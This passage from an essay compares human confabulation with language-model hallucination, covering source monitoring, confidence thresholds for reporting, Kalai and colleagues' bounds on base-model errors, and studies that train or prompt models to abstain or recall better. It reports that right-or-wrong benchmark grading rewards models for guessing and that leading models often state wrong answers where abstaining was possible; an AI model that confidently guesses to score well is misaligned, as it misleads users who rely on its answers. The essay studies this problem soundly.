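| Errors about the source | 25.1 | 12.2 | 25.7 | 30.2 |

The tests before and after treatment used material that was not in the training sessions, so patients had learned more than a set of answers. Confabulations fell by 2.85 standard deviations, and psychologists usually count 0.8 as a large effect. But the groups were small, the researchers did not assign patients at random, and the therapist knew who was in which group. An effect that large might well shrink in a bigger trial.

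The patients gave almost twice as many correct answers as before and left about the same number of questions unanswered. This does not fit well with the view that they simply gained a better monitor, because a monitor that only rejects false memories cannot add correct answers and should leave more questions unanswered. Triviño and colleagues infer that the fault lay in an early stage of retrieval and that later monitoring was intact. Feedback on errors may have taught the patients to pay attention and search their memories better.

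In 2023, Johannes Mahr and colleagues proposed that people learn from their culture how to tell remembering from imagining. They suggest that children learn through conversation which of their feelings indicate a memory and how to report them to others. If they are right, much of human monitoring comes from training. The proposal is still a hypothesis, and it assumes that people already have a feeling of remembering to interpret.

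### A generator and a monitor in a language model

Developers could build the same division into a language model. The generator would be the existing model, which produces a candidate answer from its weights. The monitor would examine how the generator arrived at the answer and estimate whether the model recalled it or made it up. The monitor could be a small classifier attached to the model's hidden states, or the same model trained to judge its own answers.

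The monitor would need counterparts to the features that people use. Research on how models recall facts suggests some candidates:

| Feature in human memory | Possible counterpart in a model |
|---|---|
| Perceptual and contextual detail | How much specific material the early layers load about the subject |
| Traces of mental effort | Whether the answer came from components that respond to this subject, or only from those that promote any answer of the right type |
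| Consistency between attempts | Whether the model gives the same answer when asked again |
| Fit with other knowledge | Whether the answer agrees with related facts or with a document |

The first two could support a quick judgment on every answer. The last two take extra computation, so the system could save them for doubtful cases and questions where a mistake would do serious harm. DeepSeek-V3's three different birthdays for Adam Kalai would fail the consistency test. The system would also need a confidence threshold that rises with the harm an error would do. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the system should answer only when the chance of being right is above 90%.

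Such a monitor would make the model's answers more accurate without necessarily making the model more informative. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. A monitor that blocks 30 of the 40 wrong answers, and 6 of the right ones by mistake, leaves 54 right and 10 wrong. Accuracy rises from 60% to 84%, but the user gets six fewer correct answers. To increase the number of correct answers, the monitor would have to do more than block answers, such as choosing the best of several candidates.

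Choosing a training signal is harder. The simplest method is to ask the model questions with known answers and train the monitor to predict which replies are right. But the monitor might learn only that questions about obscure people are difficult, which would be useful but is not source monitoring. To train a monitor on origins, developers could invent facts about fictional people, teach the model half of them, and ask about all of them. They would then know which answers the model could have learned and which it must have made up, much as psychologists know which words they read aloud and which they asked people to imagine. Testing the monitor on new topics would show whether it had learned anything general.

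The main objection is that a language model may contain nothing a monitor could use to tell recalled facts from invented ones. Human memories have no source labels either, but seeing something and imagining it are different processes that leave different traces. A model learns from textbooks and novels in the same way, and it uses many of the same internal processes to state a fact and to invent one. If stating and inventing leave no distinct traces, training a monitor to tell them apart would be like asking people to search their memory of a word list for details they never stored.

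This objection is strongest for traces left at the time of learning. Recall may still leave some, since recalling a well-learned fact about Obama could involve different components from making up a birthday to fit the question. Researchers have looked for such differences with detectors that read hidden states. Developers could also change what the model stores, as Israel and Schacter did with their drawings, by attaching the name of the source to each training text. Tests of models' source judgments could show whether they can use such labels.

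Knowing exactly where a statement came from would not settle whether it is true. *Memory of Fictional Information* points out that one source can contain both fact and fiction, such as a children's book that teaches real science through a fantasy story. People also know that unicorns are fictional without remembering who told them. If a model says that Obama was born in Chicago, a monitor could trace the answer to real sentences that link him with the city, correctly conclude that the model had not invented the link, and still accept the false answer.

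## The view that truthfulness comes from choosing what to report

Someone who can judge well whether a memory is right must still decide whether to report it. A witness who is 70% sure of a name can say it or keep it to herself, and the accuracy of her testimony depends partly on that choice. On this view, what people say is mostly right because they leave out what they doubt. That would fit the staged events at Baycrest, where participants described at most about a quarter of what had happened, but more than 90% of the details they reported were right.

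### A threshold for reporting

The most influential version of this view is in Koriat and Goldsmith's *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy* (1996). In their model, a person who is asked a question thinks of a best candidate answer, estimates the chance that it is right, and reports it only if the estimate reaches a threshold. The threshold depends on the reward for a right answer and the penalty for a wrong one. The model does not cover how the candidate came to mind.

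Suppose five people were present at an event and a witness names three of them correctly. Her quantity score is 60% and her accuracy is 100%. If she adds a fourth person who was not there, her accuracy falls to 75% while her quantity score stays at 60%. If a lawyer could make her name five people, guessing where necessary, both figures would be the number of correct names divided by five, so accuracy can exceed quantity only when people are free to say "I don't remember".

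Koriat and Goldsmith tested the model on 71 students at the University of Haifa, using 60 general knowledge questions such as the name of the first Roman emperor. Some students had to produce the answers and others chose from five options. In the first round they had to answer everything, guessing if necessary, and rate their confidence in each answer. In the second round they took the same test but could skip questions. For half of the groups, a right answer earned one shekel and a wrong answer cost one. For the others, a wrong answer cost ten. The students who had to produce their own answers did as follows:

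| Condition | Accuracy | Quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Must answer every question | 46.7% | 46.7% |
| May skip, mistakes cost 1 | 76.4% | 38.0% |
| May skip, mistakes cost 10 | 88.1% | 38.5% |

Permission to skip raised accuracy by about 30 percentage points and lowered the share of all questions answered correctly by about 9 points. The students who faced the higher penalty happened to know more, which seems to have hidden its effect on that share. After adjusting for this, and combining both kinds of test, the higher penalty raised accuracy from 81% to 89% and lowered the share answered correctly from 45% to 39%. It therefore lost more correct answers for each point of accuracy gained than permission to skip did. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, students would lose everything they had won if they made a single mistake, and a quarter of them made none.

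The students improved their accuracy almost entirely by leaving answers out. Only about 1% of their answers changed between the rounds, and those changes were as likely to be worse as better. They had given an average confidence of 89% to the answers they later reported and 29% to those they skipped. A single fixed confidence threshold for each student would account for 92% of their decisions.

Choosing what to report works only if confidence is a good guide to being right. In a second experiment, Koriat and Goldsmith gave 30 students a mixture of ordinary and misleading questions. When asked for the capital of Australia, for example, many people confidently say Sydney instead of Canberra. On the ordinary questions, letting students skip questions raised accuracy from 28% to 75%. On the misleading ones, it raised accuracy from 12% to 21%, although students needed 50% to break even. Difficulty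 doesn't explain the smaller gain, because accuracy rose from 11% to 63% on a set of ordinary questions that was just as hard.

The students applied about the same confidence threshold to both kinds of question, so they had not become careless. On the misleading questions, their confidence was a poor guide to which answers were right. R.T. was certain that she had heard about Challenger in her dorm room, so her answer would have passed almost any threshold.

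### Why a base model makes things up

A base model, which is a language model that has been pretrained but not post-trained, has learned to imitate text, and people who write about birthdays usually state them. Kalai and colleagues prove that such a model will make errors even if its training text contains none.

Their proof relates producing statements to sorting them. Take true statements from the training text, add an equal number of random false ones, and use the model to separate them, counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain cutoff. The cutoff is 1 divided by the number of possible false statements. The proof shows that

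error rate ≥ 2 × (share of statements sorted wrongly) − V/E − δ

Here V is the number of valid responses and E the number of false ones. For a birthday, the valid responses are the right date and "I don't know", while the other 364 dates are false, so V/E is very small. The last term, δ, is the difference between the share of the model's output that passes the cutoff and the share of real text that does. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero. A model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones would sort half of the statements wrongly, and the formula then implies that nearly every birthday it states is false.

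A model can learn to spell words it has rarely seen because spelling follows patterns, but it can't work out birthdays this way, so its errors about them come mostly from birthdays that were absent from the training text. Kalai and colleagues estimate how much is missing with a method by Alan Turing, which uses the share of a sample made up of items that appear only once. If 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are the only mention of that person's birthday, then about 20% of further statements from the same source will concern birthdays the model has never seen. It can only guess these, so it should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

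The exact result, which holds with at least 99% probability, is

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of facts that appear once and N is the number of training examples. If s is 20% and δ is zero, a billion examples give a minimum error rate of about 19%. A million examples give only about 8%, because the correction for sample size is larger.

A model can avoid the bound by abstaining, because abstaining raises δ. A model that gives every birthday it was trained on and answers "I don't know" for the rest makes no errors. But it gives no date in the 20% of cases where the text would have given one, so its δ is about 0.2, which cancels the bound. A model can therefore avoid inventing birthdays only if it stops imitating how often people state them. For this reason, Kalai and colleagues reject the common claim that hallucinations are inevitable. Their example is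 a system with a database and a calculator that answers a fixed set of questions and responds "I don't know" to everything else.

They call a base model with a small δ calibrated, which can be confusing because the term here concerns how often the model produces a piece of text. In the ordinary sense, a model can decline half of its questions and still be calibrated.

The theorem also has a limited connection to truth. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version by Kalai and Santosh Vempala defined a fact as anything the source documents could contain, so a model trained on Wikipedia counted as hallucinating whenever it produced a statement not in Wikipedia, even a true one. The 2025 version separates valid statements from errors, but it assumes that the training text contains no errors, which is not true of any large collection of text. It also assumes that questions follow the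 same distribution as the training text, whereas users may ask about obscure people more often than writers mention them. The 20% figure is best read as an illustration of why base models invent facts and not as a forecast for any product.

### Why the guessing survives later training

Developers could use post-training to teach a model to say "I don't know" when it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right scores better on average than "I don't know". A model that always guesses will therefore rank above an otherwise identical model that admits what it doesn't know. They examined ten popular benchmarks, including tests of science, mathematics and programming. Nine graded answers as right or wrong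 and gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth gave partial credit, but its scale could still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contained a hallucination.

Many exams give students the same incentive to guess, although some, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have deducted marks for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues suggest doing this in the main AI benchmarks and stating the rule in each question. They think another specialist test of hallucination would achieve little while the well-known rankings continue to reward guessing.

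Under their rule, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. If an answer has a probability p of being right, its average score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero when p(1 − t) is greater than (1 − p)t. Multiplying out gives p − pt > t − pt, and so p > t. Answering is therefore worthwhile only when the chance of being right, p, is above the threshold, t.

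The penalty for a mistake is 1 point at a threshold of 0.5, 3 points at 0.75, and 9 points at 0.9. (Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for 0.75, which doesn't match their formula.) At a threshold of zero, mistakes carry no penalty, so guessing can only help the score, as in ordinary right-or-wrong grading.

By the same rule, the students in Haifa should have reported any answer they thought more than 50% likely to be right when the penalty was one shekel, and only those above 91% when it was ten. Koriat and Goldsmith estimated that the students' real thresholds averaged 61% and 84%. The students were too strict under the small penalty and too lenient under the large one, but they clearly responded to the size of the penalty.

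### Two models that know the same amount

The rule also shows how much discrimination is worth to a model that is already well calibrated. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 60 right. Model A gives every answer a confidence of 0.6. Model B gives 60 answers a confidence of 0.9, and 54 of them are right. It gives the other 40 a confidence of 0.15, and 6 of those are right. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only Model B can tell its better answers from its worse ones. At a threshold of 0.75, a mistake costs 3 points:

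| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers if it answers everything | 60 | 60 |
| Score if it answers everything | −60 | −60 |
| Answers above the threshold | 0 | 60 |
| Right answers among those | 0 | 54 |
| Score if it follows the threshold | 0 | 36 |
| AUROC of its confidence | 0.5 | 0.875 |

A conventional benchmark would give both models 60%. If Model B withheld its doubtful answers, its score would fall to 54%, because 6 of those answers were right. If mistakes carry a penalty, Model B is far more useful, because withholding those answers gives it an accuracy of 90% and a quantity of 54%.

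Developers can often fix poor calibration by rescaling a model's confidence, for example by lowering it for every answer if the model is overconfident. Rescaling keeps the answers ranked in the same order, so it can't turn Model A into Model B. That requires more information about which answers are doubtful. The second view therefore depends on the first, because a good rule for reporting is of little use without a monitor that can supply the probabilities.

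### Training models to abstain

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, tried two methods on Qwen3-14B, an open model of moderate size. In the first, they used reinforcement learning, which samples several responses to a question and strengthens those that score well. They scored responses by the threshold rule, apart from a change of scale. In the second, they left the answering model unchanged and trained a selector, an adapted copy of the same model, to predict from a question and an answer whether the answer was right. The system then showed only answers whose predicted chance of being right was above the threshold.

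They trained on questions from TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia, and tested on 2,000 others. They also tested at thresholds of 65% and 85%, which the reinforcement learning had not used. Their averages work out as follows for every 100 questions:

| Method | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | 45.3 | 34.1 | 20.6 |
| Original model's answers, filtered by its own rescaled confidence | 15.6 | 4.6 | 79.8 |
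| Best version from reinforcement learning | 21.5 | 6.1 | 72.4 |
| Original model's answers, filtered by the selector | 26.4 | 4.5 | 69.1 |

Compared with simply telling the original model the threshold, the selector removed about 30 wrong answers per 100 questions but also about 19 right ones, which is a large loss. It was still clearly better than the filter based on the model's own confidence, with almost 11 more right answers and about the same number of wrong ones. It did better because it was better at telling right answers from wrong ones, as the AUROC rose from 0.78 to 0.85. Using the same training answers only to rescale the original confidence brought no improvement.

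The results of reinforcement learning varied so much between training runs that Terven and colleagues could not show that any of their changes had helped. The trained models also responded weakly to the stakes. Raising the threshold from 65% to 85% made the best version answer only 2 fewer questions in 100, and a version whose reward ignored the stated threshold responded just as much. One likely reason is that this kind of training compares several responses to the same question. If none of them is "I don't know", a higher threshold lowers every score equally, so the comparison does not change.

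The selector's benefit did not carry over reliably to new kinds of questions. On NQ-Open, another set of factual questions, the selector let through answers to only 9.5% of the questions, and 43% of those answers were wrong. Its average score was below zero, so a system that always said "I don't know" would have done better. The low score was partly due to the grading, which required an exact match with a listed answer. When the researchers checked 150 responses from both tests, they found 40 right answers marked wrong. Correcting these brought the selector's score on NQ-Open close to zero, but not reliably above it.

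An earlier round of the same project gives some direct support to Kalai and colleagues' argument about grading. The researchers trained three models in two ways, with a reward for right answers only or with a penalty for mistakes as well, and then scored them all with the penalty. The models trained with the penalty did better in all six comparisons. This is unsurprising, but it shows that rewarding only right answers can make a model guess when it shouldn't. However, only one of the six penalty-trained results was better than the score for never answering, so changing the reward was not enough.

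### Asking models to abstain

Prompting takes fewer resources than training. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) draws on Koriat and Goldsmith's model for a prompt that asks for an answer with a confidence rating, lists five principles such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence, and states how responses are scored. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and "I don't know" earns 0.4. When a model abstained, Zong, Li and colleagues asked it again and required a best guess. Like the two rounds in Haifa, this shows how many right answers the model had held back.

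They tested three models on PopQA, a set of questions that includes many little-known facts:

| Model | False answers without the prompt | False answers with it | Right answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 53.3% | 35.5% | 80.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 44.4% | 32.2% | 87.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 68.3% | 51.5% | 80.5% |

The false-answer rates are shares of the answers given, or one minus accuracy. The prompt made all three models more accurate, but they withheld between an eighth and a fifth of the right answers they could have given. A simpler instruction to say "I don't know" when unsure had erratic effects. With it, GPT-5 mini's false-answer rate was 22%, lower than with the full prompt, but the model withheld more than half of the right answers it could have given. Llama attempted only 0.2% of the questions.

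For GPT-5 mini, Zong and colleagues got slightly better results than with the full prompt by asking for a confidence rating and keeping the same number of top-rated answers. For the other two models, the full prompt was better. They also tested the full prompt with five models on three sets of questions. In 14 of the 15 combinations, it separated right answers from wrong ones better than versions that left out the principles or the reward for abstaining. The effect was strongest on PopQA and weaker on an easier set, where the models had less room to improve.

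The models did not follow the payoffs closely. With these payoffs, answering scores better on average than saying "I don't know" when the chance of being right, p, is above 70%, since p − (1 − p) is then greater than 0.4. If the models had judged their chances well and followed this rule, more than 70% of their answers would have been right. The actual shares were 64.5% for GPT-5 mini, 67.8% for Gemini and 48.5% for Llama.

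Zong and colleagues also tested more extreme payoffs, using a version of the prompt without the principles. When they raised the penalty for a mistake from 1 point to 100, GPT-5 mini should have answered only if it was more than 99% sure. Its false-answer rate barely changed, at 42.5% compared with 41.8%. When they instead raised the reward for abstaining to 40 points, abstaining was always the best choice, but the model still gave about two thirds of the right answers it had. It responded more to this change than to the higher penalty, so it may react to encouragement to abstain without weighing the numbers. The students in Haifa also missed the ideal thresholds, but they came much closer.

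### How often leading models guess

Some leading models still guess on most of the questions they can't answer from memory. AA-Omniscience, a benchmark by the testing company Artificial Analysis, asks models factual questions and records what they do when they don't get the answer right. Its hallucination rate is the share of those cases in which the model gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. Live in the Future, an undated blog, lists rates for three models from 2026:

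| Model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36% |

Newer models have since overtaken all three, and the blog is a weak source, so these figures give only a rough idea of the current state. The blog also divides each rate by the model's accuracy and concludes that GPT-5.5 gives 1.5 false answers for every correct one. That calculation is wrong because the rate covers only the questions a model failed to answer correctly, whereas accuracy covers all of them. If GPT-5.5 got 57% right, as the blog reports, its false answers would make up 86% of the remaining 43%, or about 37 in every 100 questions.

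Differences this large are hard to explain by knowledge alone, because the measure leaves out every question the model got right. They suggest that developers have considerable control over how readily a model guesses. The rate doesn't measure how useful a model is, though, since a model that refused every question would have a hallucination rate of zero.

### Accurate but useless

The obvious objection to this view is that a witness who says only that she was in the room may be accurate but no help to the court. If truthfulness only meant not saying false things, silence would be the easiest way to achieve it, and Llama's response to the simple instruction would count as a success.

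One answer is to report quantity alongside accuracy. A score such as Kalai and colleagues' does this in part, because a model that always abstains gets zero and can improve only by giving right answers. But the threshold still sets how confident a model must be before answering is better than abstaining, and no single threshold suits every use. Someone looking for ideas about a novel may accept answers that are 50% likely to be right, but a pharmacist checking a dose would not. Stating the threshold in the question at least lets the same model serve both.

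People can also give a less precise answer instead of staying silent. Goldsmith and Koriat (2008), in *The Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy and Informativeness*, call this control of grain size. A witness who isn't sure that a car was travelling at 45 miles an hour can say it was going between 40 and 50. She gives up some information, but less than if she said nothing.

Language models could do the same. Suppose a model gives a 10% chance to the most likely date for Adam Kalai's birthday but an 80% chance that it is in autumn. At a threshold of 75%, the model should not name the date, but it can say "sometime in autumn", which would be right. Kalai and colleagues propose that a model should give the most useful response in which its confidence is above the threshold. Training for this would be harder than training for abstention, because a grader would have to decide how much credit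 to give a vague answer. If every true answer got full credit, a model could score perfectly by saying that Kalai was born on some day of the year.

Better discrimination reduces the conflict between accuracy and quantity. Koriat and Goldsmith simulated a person whose candidate answers were right half the time. If that person could tell exactly which ones were right, being allowed to skip questions raised accuracy from 50% to 100% without losing any correct answers. If the person's confidence was unrelated to whether the answers were right, skipping reduced the number of correct answers and left accuracy at 50%.

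But even perfectly distinguishing correct candidate answers from wrong ones does not produce more correct answers. In Zong and colleagues' tests, changing the payoffs had little effect on how often the models' best candidate answer was wrong.

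## The view that truthfulness depends on recall itself

The third view is that people are mostly truthful because their memories are mostly right before any checking starts. If a model's recall never produces Adam Kalai's birthday, neither a monitor nor a rule for reporting can supply it. On this view, developers who want truthful models should therefore improve how the models learn and retrieve facts. In its strongest form, the view is that nobody can add truthfulness to a system with unreliable recall.

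### How far a monitor can repair poor recall

Suppose a monitor accepts 90% of the true answers it receives and 30% of the false ones. Its value depends heavily on how many of the answers were true to begin with:

| | Good recall | Poor recall |
|---|---|---|
| True candidates out of 100 | 80 | 30 |
| True answers reported | 72 | 27 |
| False answers reported | 6 | 21 |
| Accuracy of the reported answers | 92% | 56% |

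This monitor is three times as likely to accept a true answer as a false one, so it triples the odds that an answer is true. The odds rise from 4:1 to 12:1 (about 92% accuracy) with good recall, but only from 3:7 to 9:7 with poor recall. To reach 92% with poor recall, the monitor would have to accept only about 3% of false answers while still accepting 90% of true ones, and the system would still report only 27 true answers, compared with 72 with good recall. Good recall without a monitor would give 80 true answers and 80% accuracy.

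In the example, the monitor works equally well in both cases, but poor recall can also weaken the monitor, which often has to judge an answer using evidence from recall. The students in Haifa, for instance, gained least from skipping questions when they felt confident in the wrong answers that came to mind.

### Remembering as reliable imagining

Michaelian's simulation theory of memory, which he defends in *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning* (2016), fits this view. On this theory, to remember an event is to imagine one's own past through a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce mostly accurate results under normal conditions. People build a picture of the event from whatever information they have, and none of it has to come from the event itself.

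Confabulating patients also build pictures of the past, but by a process that tends to get it wrong. SD, a patient with a severe head injury, said he had won a running race the day before and that his prize was a piece of meat, which somebody had put on his right knee. He had been a runner and had once injured that knee in a race. His memory had combined pieces of real events in a way that was unlikely to match any of them. Someone who studies a list of words related to "sleep" and wrongly remembers "sleep" being on it has also made an error, but through a process that usually works.

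Michaelian writes only about people, but language models offer plausible examples of each combination:

| Process | Result | Term | Possible example in a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | True | Successful remembering | Naming Paris as the capital of France |
| Reliable | False | Misremembering | Naming Chicago as Obama's birthplace |
| Unreliable | True | Veridical confabulation | Inventing a birthday that happens to be right |
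| Unreliable | False | Falsidical confabulation | DeepSeek-V3's three birthdays for Kalai |

Michaelian also counts a story that is true by luck as confabulation, because the same faulty process produces both true and false stories. He treats relearning separately. Someone who has forgotten an event and reads about it in a diary contributes none of the content, much like a model that copies a dissertation title from a CV.

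Another philosopher, Felipe De Brigard, reached a similar position by asking what memory is for. In *Is memory for remembering?* (2014), he argues that many everyday memory errors are not malfunctions, because remembering is only one task of a larger system. This system recombines pieces of past experience to imagine what might have happened and what could happen next.

De Brigard's later paper, *Simulationism and Memory Traces*, describes a 1981 experiment by Brewer and Treyens that illustrates the point. People waited in an office and then took a surprise test on which objects had been there. They were more likely to "remember" an absent object if it was one they would expect to find in an office. The same expectations usually make recall more accurate.

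An invented birthday is likewise a normal result of pretraining, so developers shouldn't expect to find a broken part to repair. But normal errors can still do harm, and developers can train a model further for a different purpose.

### Memory as a link to the past

The main rival to the simulation theory is the causal theory, which the philosophers Martin and Deutscher set out in 1966. In *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation*, Bernecker (2017) defends a version in which a memory must depend on what the person originally experienced or learned. If that had been different, the person would now seem to remember something different. Confabulation lacks this dependence, so a confabulated story can match the past only by luck.

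Bernecker gives the example of Jane, whose severe depression turns every friendly encounter into an unfriendly one in her memory. She meets Jennifer, who openly dislikes her, and later recalls the meeting correctly. On this theory, Jane doesn't truly remember the meeting, because she would have recalled it as unfriendly however Jennifer had behaved.

Bernecker objects that the simulation theory doesn't explain why memory is reliable. If nothing carries information from past events to present memories, it is hard to see why the two match so often. Michaelian thinks good inference could be enough to make memory reliable. People may be able to imagine future events reliably, even though they have no memories of those events.

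He also argues that a causal link is not enough for remembering. A confabulating patient might invent a whole day with his wife and get only her dress right, because of a real trace of that day. The trace helped to produce the story, but the patient isn't remembering the day. This is a good objection to theories that require only some trace, but it is weaker against Bernecker's version, because most of the patient's story would have been the same whatever had happened.

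De Brigard has since moved closer to the causal side. He objects that Michaelian makes reliability a brute fact, and he now thinks that any explanation of remembering needs memory traces. Suppose he and a friend watch a boat capsize, and the next day only he can recall it. Something that lasted from one day to the next must explain the difference.

The causal theory seems stronger for arbitrary facts. Good inference can fill in what an office probably contained, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday. A system that reliably gives the right birthdays from memory must have kept some information about them.

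### What the two theories imply for language models

A language model produces true and false statements by the same general process. On the simulation theory, this doesn't count against the model, because people do the same and what matters is how often the process is right. But it is hard to say what counts as one process. A model might be right about nearly every capital city and hardly any obscure birthdays, so its reliability depends on how the questions are grouped. Philosophers call this the generality problem, and De Brigard raises it for human memory. Developers can deal with it by measuring reliability separately for different kinds of question and improving recall where reliability is low.

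On the causal theory, it matters whether an answer depends on what the model learned. Suppose developers train two copies of a model on texts that differ only in a fictional singer's date of birth, which is 3 May in one and 9 October in the other. If each copy later gives the date in its training text, the answers depend on the text. If both give 1 January, the answer is invented. An answer that depends on the text can still be false, because the text may be wrong. Bernecker therefore also requires a memory to be accurate.

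The causal theory gives a monitor something more definite to look for than reliability, which is a tendency across many answers and cannot be judged from one. If an answer depends on a learned fact, that dependence might leave signs inside the model.

### Hinton and Marcus

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has argued that models confabulate just as people do. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of neural networks, transcribes a talk in *Deconstructing Geoffrey Hinton's weakest argument* in which Hinton said that confabulations are "exactly what people do". The talk was probably the Toronto lecture of 27 October 2023 described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk on responsible AI*. Hinton added that models store weights and not text, so they can't be pasting together passages from the web.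 His example of a person confabulating was Marcus, who he thought was making up how models work.

Marcus replied that people rarely make things up entirely unless they have certain disorders. ChatGPT had written that he owned a pet chicken named Henrietta, and he suspects that it confused him with Gary Oswalt, who illustrated a book called *Henrietta Gets a Nest*. He also pointed out that very different mechanisms can cause similar errors, and that models sometimes reproduce long passages of their training text.

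Hinton is right that both people and models fill gaps with plausible material, but "exactly" overstates the similarity. SD's prize is at least as odd as the chicken, but SD had a brain injury. Healthy adults fabricated almost nothing when they retold fictional stories.

Marcus argues in another post, *Humans versus Machines*, that the problem lies in the design of language models. Everything they state, true or false, comes from one process of statistical reconstruction, which would make some errors even with perfect data. He expects better AI to have a different structure in which facts are "first-class citizens", which suggests that the system would represent them explicitly. For example, a system that looked up birthdays in a table would not need to invent them. It could still be wrong if the table contained an error or the system matched a question to the wrong entry.

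The accurate accounts people gave at Baycrest are good evidence that high accuracy doesn't require explicit records. Marcus's claim that language models can't check facts is out of date. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash check statements with a search engine. In a small sample that people reviewed, the model was right almost every time it gave a verdict.

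### Missing facts or failed access

A model that gets a fact wrong may never have learned it, or may have learned it and failed to retrieve it. Better retrieval can help only in the second case. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two cases by testing 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as the fact that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

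To test whether a model had stored a fact, the researchers gave it the Wikipedia text up to the point where the answer appears and asked it to continue the text or to answer a question about the missing part. To test recall, they asked four questions without the text, two in each direction, such as where Oasis played its first gig and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. They ran each task eight times, and a model passed if more than half of its gradable answers were right. It counted as having stored the fact if it passed either task with the text, but as knowing it only if it passed all four questions without the text.

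The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26% to 34% when they had to answer immediately, and 11% to 12% even when they could reason before answering. Within the Gemma 3 family, the smallest model failed to store 85% of the facts, and the largest failed to store 23%. As the models grew, more of their errors came from failed recall.

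Recall was worst for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most visited Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited. But it could immediately recall only 63% of the rare facts it had stored, compared with 85% of the popular ones.

GPT-5 also recalled more stored facts when the question followed the order of the original text (83%) than when it reversed that order (74%). Reversed questions were no harder when the researchers offered four possible answers, so models can sometimes recognize an answer that they can't produce. A monitor could use this ability to choose between recalled answers, but only if the right one is among them.

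The gap between storage and recall comes partly from how they are defined, because passing one task out of two is much easier than passing four out of four. If a model had an independent 93% chance of passing each task, it would count as having stored 99.5% of the facts but as knowing only 75%. The definitions can't explain the whole gap, since GPT-5 failed to recall 17% of its stored facts even when the questions followed the original order.

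The results may also apply only to fairly prominent facts. Calderon and colleagues chose Wikipedia partly because developers are likely to train on it, whereas the lower bound on a base model's errors comes from facts that rarely appear in its training text. Better retrieval would not help a model give a birthday that was never in that text.

### Whether better recall reduces errors

Reasoning before answering is one way to improve recall. In models built to reason, it recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that Calderon and colleagues had found to be stored but not immediately available, compared with only 5% to 20% of the facts that the models did not seem to have stored. This suggests that reasoning helped mainly by retrieving facts rather than working them out. People do something similar when a name is on the tip of their tongue and they think of related things until it comes back.

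To find out why reasoning helps, Gekhman and colleagues switched it on and off in the same model. Part of the benefit came from extra computation. They replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think", repeated until it was as long as the original. Compared with answering immediately, this meaningless text raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified, a set of hard factual questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions, an easier set.

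The rest of the benefit came largely from recalling related facts. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning, the model gave the wrong name. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. The researchers then removed the statement that contained the answer, supplied the remaining facts as context and switched reasoning off. The model still answered correctly. Meaningless text of the same length didn't help.

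Developers can also train models to recall better. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, used reinforcement learning that rewarded right answers and did not let the models reason first. They removed any test question about a fact that had appeared in the training questions, so the models could not do better by memorizing answers. Accuracy rose by about 27% on average relative to the starting level, with large gains on Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, but no meaningful gains on SimpleQA:

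| Model | Natural Questions, before | Natural Questions, after | SimpleQA, before | SimpleQA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.2% | 46.4% | 5.4% | 4.7% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 22.8% | 36.9% | 3.6% | 4.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21.4% | 34.1% | 4.2% | 3.9% |

The training seems to have made facts easier to retrieve without adding new ones. The researchers drew 128 answers to each question from the original models before training. If the right answer appeared 9 to 16 times, the trained model gave it as its main answer about 52% of the time. If the right answer never appeared, the trained model gave it only 6% to 13% of the time. One or two attempts at a question after training did about as well as 16 to 32 attempts before. With 256 attempts, the original models nearly caught up with the trained ones.

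Learning what kind of answer the test expected can't account for most of the models' gain. Ordinary fine-tuning on the correct answers would have taught them that too, but it helped much less, and it slightly lowered Llama's accuracy on Natural Questions.

This training changed the models' best candidate answers, which the payoffs in Zong and colleagues' prompts had mostly failed to do. But even the trained Llama model was wrong on more than half of Natural Questions, and the reward gave it no incentive to say "I don't know". With the invented monitor from the start of this section, 56% of Llama's reported answers would be right before training and 72% after it, and the number of right answers reported per 100 questions would rise from 27 to about 42. This assumes that the monitor works as well after training as before, which Yang and colleagues did not test.

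### A monitor inside recall

The third view leaves room for monitoring, even on Michaelian's own account. In experiments that plant a memory of getting lost in a shopping mall, participants first imagine the event at the experimenter's request. Their imagination works normally, but they later mistake the imagined event for a real one. Michaelian calls this a source monitoring error or a similar failure of self-assessment. He concludes that successful remembering "presumably" also requires adequate monitoring, but leaves the details for future work.

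If monitoring is part of remembering, one should judge the reliability of recall and checking together. The invented system with good recall is then 92% reliable, not 80%. But even when judged this way, the system with poor recall is only 56% reliable with the same monitor.
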